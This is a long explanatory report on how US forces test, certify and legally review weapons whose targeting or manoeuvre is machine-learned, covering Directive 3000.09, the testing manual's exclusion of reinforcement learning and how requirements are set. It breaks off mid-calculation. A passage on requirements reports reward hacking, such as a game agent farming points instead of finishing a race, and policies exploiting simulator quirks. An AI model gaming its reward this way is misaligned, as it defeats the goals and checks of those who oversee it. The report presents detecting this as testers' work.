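# Testing and Certifying Weapons That Learn to Select and Engage Targets

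## How weapons are tested and what changes when the weapon has learned its behaviour

Before an armed force issues a weapon to its units, it tests whether the weapon meets its specification and whether troops can fight with it. Lawyers also check that the weapon is lawful. In the United States this work has fixed stages, most of which have their own responsible organisation, and leads to a decision on whether to produce or field the weapon. The Pentagon designed the stages for weapons whose behaviour engineers had written down. A conventional missile follows a guidance law that somebody chose, so a tester can read that law and calculate what the missile should do. With machine learning, engineers supply examples or a scoring rule, and a training process then sets thousands or millions of numerical parameters, called weights. Nobody chooses these weights one by one, so testers have no chosen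 law from which to calculate what the weapon should do.

### From specification to fielding

Take a missile that an aircraft launches at armoured vehicles, with a seeker that homes on a heat pattern its designers specified. The service that wants it starts by stating what it must do: how far it must fly, in what weather, against which vehicles. A program manager, the official who runs the purchase, then brings testers, engineers and users together to write a test and evaluation master plan. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), this plan is an agreement between the program manager and the testers on how much testing the program needs. It ties each coming decision to the measurements that officials must have in hand before they take it. (The department now also uses the name Department of War; these documents carry the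 older one.)

Developmental testing comes next. Contractors and government engineers share this work, which provides feedback on the design before initial production, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. They run the missile's seeker on a bench, then carry the missile under a wing without launching it, then fire it at targets on an instrumented range. Engineers pick the conditions and may repair the design between shots. They produce test reports and a list of faults. The service then holds a readiness review of those results, the remaining technical risks and the safety certificates, and certifies that the program can move on.

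Each military department has an operational test agency that runs the operational test and reports to the service chief, so the program manager does not evaluate his or her own program. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the governing instruction, requires missiles that are built the way production missiles will be and carry the software intended for the field. Trained crews launch them in realistic combat conditions against a representative threat. The manufacturer's staff may help only as much as they would in a real deployment. The agency then writes a report. For programs on a joint oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also approves the test plan beforehand, analyses the data independently and writes a second report. A major program may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E's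 report has reached the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

Live-fire testing overlaps with the other testing because it begins on components while engineers can still change them. For a missile, it mainly measures lethality. Testers fire production-standard rounds at representative vehicles and record how many rounds it takes to defeat the target and, where it matters, what damage occurs outside it. Their report accompanies the operational test report. For an aircraft or a vehicle, they would also shoot at the system itself to learn whether it and its crew survive.

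Separately, lawyers under the Judge Advocate General of the purchasing service examine whether the weapon is lawful and write an opinion. An official known as the milestone decision authority then receives the reports and the opinion and decides whether to produce and field the missile. The missile may need a follow-on operational test later if it is modified, faces a new threat or is given a new mission.

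The independent part of this system has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026); by September the office had 45. His reorganisation also abolished two directorates, one of which had covered emerging technologies. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, though some of the dropped programs had finished testing or ended. The list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which lets the services prototype and field new equipment quickly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. It described a higher risk that shortfalls would go undocumented,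 but did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that testers had missed. In August 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The watchdog group POGO has archived copies of the annual reports and oversight lists, but outsiders will find it harder to learn what DOT&E concludes about new weapons.

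### Three meanings of "certify"

Somebody who asks whether a weapon "is certified" may have any of three findings in mind.

Part of certification is establishing that the system is safe to operate, meaning that the missile will not go off on the rack and the drone will not stray into an airliner's path. The program manager works out which certificates the weapon needs, and several bodies issue them. A service's airworthiness authority, for example, certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly.

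The operational test agency and DOT&E also each judge whether the weapon is effective and suitable. The Department of Defense defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested conditions. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system in satisfactory field use, including its reliability, maintenance, training and safety. Neither body grants permission to proceed. The rule on low-rate production requires DOT&E to submit its report, but the report need not be favourable, so the decision authority can go ahead with a weapon that the testers thought poor.

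The remaining sense is that the weapon is lawful, which the service's lawyers determine. For some autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09 also requires top Pentagon officials to review and approve the weapon as a matter of policy.

None of these findings implies another. A laser built to blind soldiers permanently could be safe for its crew and very effective, but a 1995 treaty protocol would ban it. An airworthy drone may attack the wrong trucks. The same flaw in a learned model can also concern different authorities for different reasons. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model that reacts sharply to small changes in its input concerns the airworthiness authority because it is unpredictable, and the officials applying Directive 3000.09 because it could cause unintended attacks.

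### Where the learned parts sit

Attacking a target involves five tasks. The weapon or its crew must detect an object, which means distinguishing it from the background in the sensor data. They must also identify what it is, such as a tank or a school bus, select it for attack, manoeuvre into position, and fire.

US policy calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on learning. Hand-written code can select targets, and a learned model might only draw boxes on an operator's screen. The Department of Defense's guidebook likewise separates autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of doing it. The guidebook also excludes AI that follows human-written rules, which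 is ordinary software to a tester.

Developers use supervised learning mostly for detection and identification. They show a model many images labelled "tank" or "truck", and training adjusts the model's weights until its labels match theirs. In use, the model returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.93". An operator or a hand-written threshold then turns that score into a selection. Because testers know the correct label for every test image, they can count the trucks that the model called tanks and the tanks it missed.

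Reinforcement learning suits manoeuvre, where a long series of choices leads to one result. The guidebook's examples of its use include vehicle navigation, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons. Testers have no correct answer against which to check each choice. They can't say what the correct stick position was 41 seconds into a dogfight, but they can check how the fight ended and whether the aircraft broke a limit on the way. If developers also let the learned policy choose among opponents or fire, one network makes those decisions along with the manoeuvring, and testers may be unable to measure each function separately. The department left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to a later edition.

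### How a policy learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem small enough to follow in full. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs flew simulated F-16s one against one, and the team's program came second.

The policy receives an observation fifty times per simulated second. The observation is a set of numbers giving the position, speed, attitude and fuel of its own aircraft, and the position, velocity and attitude of the opponent's. The policy then outputs an action, which sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator advances both aircraft by a fiftieth of a second and returns a reward.

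The contest scored damage. An aircraft hurt its opponent whenever the opponent lay within a 2-degree cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The rate of damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet, so 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500. A beginner flying more or less at random may never bring its nose onto the target, and then it has no signal to learn from. The team therefore wrote extra rewards. Two of their three basic policies paid a penalty at every step for pointing away from the opponent: about 0.73 points with the nose 90 degrees off, 0.20 at 5 degrees and nothing when dead on. Approaching the 1,000-foot floor, below which an aircraft lost the match, cost up to 4 points.

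Now suppose the nose is 5 degrees off and the policy rolls left. A moment later the angle is a little smaller, and so is the penalty. A second network, called the critic, had already predicted how much reward would follow from rolling left in that situation. The training program compares its prediction with

reward received + 0.99 × the critic's value for the new situation

and adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the gap. The factor of 0.99 makes distant rewards count for slightly less than near ones. The program then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions the critic rates highly become more likely. It repeats this over tens of thousands of engagements, and the basic policies needed up to a month of training to reach their best. The developers never wrote "roll left". They wrote the rewards, and the manoeuvre followed from them, for better or worse.

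This policy did only one of the five jobs, manoeuvring. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position without sensor noise, there was only one opponent to select, and damage accrued automatically once the geometry was right. Winning under those conditions shows that a policy can manoeuvre but doesn't test whether it can find or recognise a target.

### Four things people call nondeterminism

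Officials and engineers often describe learned weapons as "nondeterministic". The word covers at least four different properties, and they call for different tests.

Chance enters training at many points, so running the same recipe twice produces different models. Pope and colleagues drew starting positions and opponents at random, and their policy tried random actions as it learned. Two policies trained with their recipe might win equally often but fail in different situations. Test results therefore apply to the particular set of weights tested and are only suggestive about a model from another run.

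**Policies that choose actions at random.** The algorithm in the dogfight example learns a probability for each possible action. Its training objective includes a bonus for spreading probability across actions, so that the policy keeps trying different ones. Engineers can remove this randomness after training by always taking the most likely action, but they might keep some of it because a predictable fighter is easier to shoot down. Two identical trials can then end differently, so the tester needs repeated trials and ordinary statistics. This is the most familiar of the four problems, because conventional missiles also miss some of the time.

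**Fixed policies that are hard to predict.** A policy with frozen weights and no randomness always gives the same output for identical input, but a slightly different input may produce a very different output. Aircraft testers know that performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they can add test points there. The Department of Defense warns that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes occur, and that they may be scattered across the whole range of conditions. Testers using standard methods measure performance at chosen points and assume that it varies smoothly in between. With a learned model, this tends to make the system look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour.

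A field test can make such a policy look random when it is not, because no range crew can exactly reproduce the light, angle and sensor noise of an earlier trial. Pope and colleagues had the same problem even in simulation. Given the same inputs, the same network returned outputs that differed by around one part in a million on a different type of graphics chip. These differences compounded fifty times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Repeating the same trial would not have told the team much about the cause, which they suspected was rounding. To address it, they trained the network with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two.

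The guidebook allows for systems that go on learning in service, and tells testers to expect their performance to change over time. For weapons this is mostly a possibility for now, because developers generally freeze the weights before use. The dogfight example suggests why. Its training needed a simulator that could score every step, a large store of past experience and a rack of processors, none of which an aircraft has in combat. In-service learning is also hard to reconcile with the operational test, which has to use the software intended for the field. A policy whose weights changed after the test would no longer be the one the crews had flown.

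Developers retrain the weapon's model between releases. They collect new data, train a new model, freeze it and send it out. Each release stays fixed while in use, but over a year the weapon may change as much as if it had been learning continuously, so somebody has to decide which releases need testing again.

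## Deciding which rules apply to the weapon

Before a US program office plans any tests, it has to work out what kind of weapon it has. The type of weapon determines whether top Pentagon officials must approve it and which testing procedures the testers must follow. Directives set policy for the whole Department of Defense, instructions and manuals explain how to follow that policy, and guidebooks offer optional advice.

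The central document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending in late July, and the department appears not to have published it by early December. Program offices therefore still work from the January 2023 text.

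### Who selects the target

The directive covers armed platforms and guided munitions, lethal or not. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed platforms. It would normally not cover an unarmed drone that finds tanks with a learned recogniser and reports them to an artillery crew, even though the drone's mistakes could lead the crew to shell the wrong vehicle.

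A weapon within the directive's scope is classed as autonomous if it selects and engages its own targets, even if a supervisor can stop it. The department calls it "operator-supervised" if the supervisor can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects individual targets or "specific target groups", but the software may still find and track objects, identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, decide when to fire and steer the weapon in the last seconds of flight. A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks, rather than a type of target. A weapon that an operator sends against four tanks on a ridge is semi-autonomous even if its software decides which tank to hit first, but a weapon sent to attack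 any tank of a given model that it finds in the valley is autonomous.

Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because nobody confirms which object the seeker has locked onto. The department counts them as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Tan points out that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The same missile could fall into either category, depending on how far away the crew launches it and how long it searches. The directive sets no minimum for the probability that only chosen targets are in view.

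This rule matters more when a weapon has learned to recognize targets. A seeker that can tell a tank from a truck across a wide area gives commanders a reason to launch with only a rough idea of where the tanks are. At some point the crew is no longer selecting targets, although nobody has changed the missile. The directive forbids combatant commanders, who run military operations, from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require senior approval unless they have obtained it. But they can comply only if they notice that their tactics have moved the weapon into another category.

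### Exemptions from senior review

An autonomous weapon needs approval from top officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use falls under paragraph 1.2.d. That paragraph exempts four kinds of weapon:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are supposed to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only materiel (equipment) and protect either an installation with personnel or a platform with people aboard.
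- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example a radio-frequency beam that stalls an engine.

As written, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for defending crewed ships. It does not mention local defence or require that the attack be sudden or massed. A gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt in more situations than the same gun on a destroyer. The text does not settle whether an armed drone escorting other drones would be acting in defence if it attacked a missile launcher before the launcher fired. This question will come up more often as armed forces buy more uncrewed vehicles.

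None of the exemptions depends on how the developer made the software. A defensive weapon that runs on a few pages of hand-written rules gets the same treatment as one that runs on a policy trained with reinforcement learning, if they do the same job.

The military department or agency that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it for review. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs review. The group includes representatives of the policy, research, legal and testing offices and the Joint Staff. If the owner concludes that the weapon is exempt, department guidance should require it to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not assign anyone to check the conclusion, so an overly broad reading of an exemption could go unchallenged. Exempt weapons still need a legal review and the testing described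 below.

### What the senior officials verify

A weapon that is not exempt must be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Each approval requires three officials. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first approval and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

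Formal development begins at Milestone B in a major program and after the preliminary design review in other programs. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use under any acquisition route, including the faster "middle tier" route and prototype projects. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a unit can try out an autonomous prototype on a training range without the fielding approval, but it needs that approval before taking the prototype to war.

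| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | The equipment, interfaces, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed this |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intends; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
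| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards are in place, and so is a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability to a sufficient standard | Testing assesses these under realistic conditions and has shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
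| Operators | No separate item | Training is available, and trained operators can readily understand the interface and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Two of the most concrete items, the limits on an attack and the risk to non-targets, appear only on the list for formal development. Officials at that stage are judging a design, which is reasonable for a conventional weapon because the design contains its targeting logic. A reinforcement-learned policy may not exist yet. The program can show the policy's architecture, rewards and training plan, but nobody will know how the policy behaves until it has been trained and can be tested. A trained policy will exist by the fielding review, but the list for that review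 has no separate item requiring officials to check whether the policy stays within those limits. The directive's general policy still requires testing to address the limits, so a careful reviewer would check anyway.

The list for fielding contains no pass mark either. Officials must verify that testing assesses performance in a way that fits the harm an unintended engagement could cause, and they then decide whether the results are good enough.

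Fast reprogramming may be difficult to demonstrate for a learned policy. If testers find that hand-written code makes the weapon turn the wrong way in some situation, an engineer can often change the rule responsible. With a learned policy, the engineer changes the rewards or training scenarios and retrains, which may also change the weapon's behavior in situations the engineer did not mean to affect. Training may take weeks, as it did for Pope and colleagues. Developers could meet the requirement sooner by adding a hand-written limit around the policy, which would leave the policy itself unchanged.

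In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need. The waiver covers only the review requirements, so the department must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

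### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) called for testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and is robust against failure. The 2023 version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence."

One could read the change as a retreat, since it lets officials accept a risk that the older text seemed to rule out. The new wording also describes more accurately what tests can do, since no finite set of trials can guarantee how a learned policy will behave in conditions between those tested.

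The word "sufficient" in the new phrase is a problem because the directive gives no number for it. The directive ties the standard to the consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could hit a crowd should face a tougher standard than one that could hit an empty boat. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive's definition of failure shows that the department aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest level possible. A program office therefore has to propose a standard and persuade the reviewers to accept it.

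The change in wording may not have been meant to lower the standard. The section of the 2023 directive that sets out the testing requirements keeps the old word, stating that their purpose is to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated.

Officials and critics agreed that the revision was modest overall but disagreed about whether that was enough. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. He attributed its timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that the text did not radically change the policy, and therefore considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. One person whom Breaking Defense interviewed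 thought the main improvement was that the new text explained whom to approach and how to start a review, which the old text had left unclear.

### The gap for reinforcement learning

The directive requires testing and sets its purpose. Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued in December 2024 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives operational testers more detail. It applies to every acquisition pathway and to secret programs. Testers following it evaluate the learned model on its own and then inside the weapon, using test data that the developers have never seen. They check whether compressing the model to fit the weapon's processor has changed its behaviour. They also study how well the crew and the machine work together, and what happens when the model is wrong.

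The manual concentrates on supervised learning, which the department considers the most mature area for such testing. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department committed to updating the manual when procedures for these techniques mature, but it set no date and did not define maturity.

The exclusion makes sense on technical grounds. Much of the manual concerns datasets, which are useful to a tester who knows the right answer for each item. In a dogfight, there is no right answer for each movement of the stick. The department would have had to write different procedures, and it evidently did not think it had good ones.

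The result is still awkward, because testers need guidance on reinforcement learning more than on any other technique. A policy trained this way may, for example, exploit a quirk of its simulator that doesn't exist in the real world.

The exclusion does not exempt such a weapon from testing. Directive 3000.09 applies regardless of learning method, acquisition route or degree of Pentagon oversight. It requires developmental and operational tests that include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and evidence that the AI is robust. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, and changes after the initial operational test require further testing. Designers must use technologies that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, which is difficult with a network that turns sensor readings directly into control movements.

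Instruction 5000.98, the general rule for operational testing, also applies to the program. So the testers of a reinforcement-learned weapon have the same duties as other testers but less guidance on how to carry them out. This also weakens the independent check on their work. A program on the oversight list needs DOT&E's agreement to skip any of the manual's procedures for supervised models, but the manual has no such procedures for reinforcement-learned policies. DOT&E still approves the operational test plan and can demand more testing, but it has to justify those demands using general requirements.

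Many weapons will combine techniques. A drone might recognise vehicles with a supervised model and manoeuvre with a reinforcement-learned policy. The manual applies to AI-enabled *systems*, but the exclusion is for particular *techniques*, so the most natural reading is that the manual covers the recogniser and not the manoeuvring policy. However, the manual also requires testers to evaluate how the recogniser works with the drone's other components, and the policy is one of them, since it controls where the camera points and the angle from which it views a truck. A program office would be wise to test the whole drone under the manual and devise extra tests for the policy, though the text could be read as requiring less.

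The department also issued guidebooks on developmental testing in February and September 2025. They are advisory, so a program manager who ignores them breaks no rule, but a program can bind itself to parts of them by writing those parts into a contract or its test plan. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns of abrupt changes in a model's behaviour but leaves most of reinforcement learning to a later edition, so the guidebooks do not fill the gap in the manual.

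### Three weapons under the rules

**A missile with learned terminal guidance.** Suppose developers replace an anti-tank missile's hand-designed heat-pattern seeker with a model trained on labelled images. The operator selects a tank and launches, and the model keeps the missile on that tank for the last few seconds. The missile is semi-autonomous because the directive expressly allows software to provide terminal guidance to a target that an operator has selected. It therefore needs no senior review. The manual applies to the model because the developers used supervised learning. If they had trained the steering by trial and error instead, the manual would not cover the steering, but the missile would still be semi-autonomous.

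If the service later adds a mode in which the missile flies to an area and attacks any tank it recognises there, the missile becomes autonomous and needs both approvals. Having a semi-autonomous mode does not exempt it, because the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode.

A crewed warship has an **operator-supervised defence system** whose guns and interceptors can choose and engage incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor watches and can stop them. This system is autonomous, but it is exempt from senior review if it engages only materiel, in local defence of the ship, against sudden or massed attacks.

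If the developer replaces the hand-written rules for assigning interceptors with a reinforcement-learned policy, the exemption still holds because the weapon's use hasn't changed, but the manual no longer covers the part that makes the decisions. A system that selects and engages targets by a learned rule is then subject to neither senior review nor the department's specific procedures for testing AI. This gap exists because the directive classifies weapons by use, the manual classifies them by technique, and nobody has written a rule for a weapon that falls outside both.

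Under the directive, the sailor supervising the weapon must be able to end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. In a massed attack, he or she may have only seconds to notice that the policy has selected a friendly helicopter. An operational test can measure whether a person can notice the error and stop the engagement in time, and any program that relies on this exemption should include that measurement in its test plan.

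**A reinforcement-learned aircraft that chooses its own targets** patrols an area, decides which aircraft to attack and fires. It is autonomous and no exemption fits, so it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. A ground controller who can call it back makes it operator-supervised, but it still doesn't qualify for an exemption because it is not defending a ship or a base. The manual does not apply to its learned policy. Top officials would therefore examine this weapon most closely, while the testers reporting to them would have the least detailed procedures.

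A modest change to the concept would exempt the aircraft from senior review. An operator would designate one particular flight of four enemy aircraft, and the same policy would decide how to manoeuvre, which of the four to attack first and when to shoot. If the aircraft had no other mode, it would count as semi-autonomous, because the flight is a specific target group and the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to rank selected targets and time its own fire. The operator's choice removes one serious danger, that the policy might itself select an airliner as a target. But the policy could still lose track of the flight and attack something else. Testers would need to examine almost the same learned behaviour in both versions.

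### The push for speed and the bill in Congress

NSPM-11 was part of a wider effort to get AI into service quickly. In June 2026 Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technological change.

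Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive older weapons, much as English longbows beat armoured French knights at Agincourt. If he is right, a force that takes years to approve each drone may go to war with too few of them, or with models the enemy has already learned to jam. The planners want the command to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They will ask Congress to give the command its own acquisition powers. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

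Delay does real harm, and requiring three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to review a drone twice will cause some delay. But the 2023 directive still applies if the Pentagon creates a new command or uses a faster purchasing route, because it binds combatant commands and covers fielding by any route. Officials can relieve a program of the senior review only by granting a waiver or changing the directive. The content of the update that NSPM-11 ordered is therefore important, as is whether Congress will put the review into law.

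In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the existing review into law and adding criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. Programs would report failures, unintended behaviour and near misses to a central repository. The bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon sought to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

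A rule that required a learned weapon to record the *logic* of a target selection would be hard to meet. A designer can store all the sensor data and everything the policy then did, but the reasoning in between is arithmetic on a very large number of weights, and an investigator would learn little from a log of it. The difficulty would depend largely on whether officials accepted such a log as a record of the weapon's logic.

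Most of this language came from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The main source was a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision meant to keep human authority over lethal force. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In its text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary says the bill would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The committee disagreed with the Pentagon about how much of the checking the department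 should be free to change by itself, but was not trying to stop these weapons.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, an alternative testing pathway for designated programs, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. None of its section headings mentions the senior review of autonomous weapons, but the Senate committee's rules could still appear under another title. Unless Congress enacts them, the Pentagon can rewrite or abolish the senior review on its own authority.

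## Writing requirements and building the test data

Once a program office knows which rules cover its weapon, it must define what the weapon has to do in terms testers can measure, including the thresholds that Directive 3000.09 does not specify. If the weapon learns, the office must also decide which data and scenarios the developers may use for training and which ones the testers will withhold from them.

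### From a mission to a requirement

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches a valley and attacks armoured vehicles. Testers could not measure a mission statement like "find and destroy enemy armour", so the program office starts by describing the operational space, meaning the full range of conditions, targets, opponents and tasks the army wants the drone to handle. That includes the types of vehicle, season, light, vegetation, number of civilian trucks on the road and whether crews hide their tanks under nets.

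The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test organisations to define this space and to develop a rationale for how the system performs across all of it. They need a rationale because they can't test every combination. Twelve factors with six settings each give about 2.2 billion combinations. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the likely number for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions.

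The office also has to define the limits of the space. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". This helps commanders only if they can tell when the weapon has left that scope. They can check that there is no snow on the ground and that visibility exceeds three kilometres, but not whether the valley resembles the training data. Troops also find uses for weapons beyond their original scope. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it.

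Requirements for autonomous behaviour tend to be either too detailed or too vague. The Department of Defense illustrates both problems with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers may write such detailed rules that they conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list will omit something that later turns up in the workspace. Or they may remove every behaviour from the requirements as untestable, leaving the designer with only a general aim. The department advises programs to specify what the system should achieve, and to specify how only when the method itself matters. The method sometimes matters for a weapon, because a drone should not fly through a friendly helicopter's airspace to reach its target.

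In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) describe requirements based on comparisons with people as problematic. If a drone must detect tanks "as well as a human", the tester has to ask which human, how tired that person is, and whether the standard is their average or best performance.

Each threshold should depend on how much harm would result if the weapon failed to meet it. Kapusta and colleagues use the US military's standard definition of risk, which combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A tank that the drone overlooks may shell friendly infantry, although a second drone might still find it. An attack on a bus kills civilians and cannot be undone, so the threshold for wrong attacks should be much stricter than the one for missed targets.

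Suppose officials will accept at most one attack on a wrong object in 100 missions, and the drone examines 10,000 objects per mission. If it attacks without asking anyone, it may mistake no more than one object in a million for a target. Officials have to set the limit of one in 100 because it is a judgement about acceptable harm. A tester can calculate the resulting error rate per object for them, preferably before they sign the requirement.

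An average detection rate can hide a dangerous weakness. If one test image in ten shows snow, a drone that finds 95% of tanks overall might find 98% in clear weather but only 68% in snow. An army that expects to fight in winter should set a separate minimum detection rate for snow.

### Why a reward is not a requirement

Developers who use reinforcement learning already have a measure of the policy's performance in the reward function. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls it the "natural metric" for such a model, on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward.

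Developers choose a reward partly because it helps the policy learn, so it can differ from what the military wants. Pope and colleagues penalised their simulated F-16 for pointing its nose away from the opponent, but no air force values where the nose points for its own sake. They also discounted future reward by 1% per step, with fifty steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. But a commander cares just as much about losing the aircraft in ten seconds as about losing it now.

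A policy can also collect reward in a way its designers did not intend, which engineers call reward hacking. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

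The agent earned an excellent reward, but its first run would have failed a requirement to finish the race. Testers need to derive measures from the mission and calculate them separately from the reward. For an air combat policy, these could include the share of fights won, the number of times the aircraft flew below its minimum altitude, and the fuel left at the end. If the reward keeps rising during training while the share of wins stays flat, something is probably wrong. The Department of Defense describes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking as a key function of developmental testing, and testers can't do that from the reward alone.

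Developers should sometimes add the testers' measures to the reward, but testers have good reason to keep some measures out of it, much as they keep some images out of the training data. Some failures are too rare to come up often in training, and some measures are hard to compute in a simulator, such as whether a human wingman can anticipate what the aircraft will do. The policy may also learn to exploit a measure once it is part of the reward.

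### Precision, recall and rare targets

A recogniser makes two kinds of error: it can miss a target, or it can report a target that isn't there. Recall is the share of real targets that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct:

recall = true detections / (true detections + missed targets)

precision = true detections / (true detections + false detections)

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the model reports as targets. A model can have a low false alarm rate and still have very low precision.

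Suppose the drone examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its recall is 95% and its false alarm rate is 1%. On average it detects 9.5 of the 10 targets. It also reports 1% of the other 9,990 objects, which gives 99.9 false detections. Its precision is therefore

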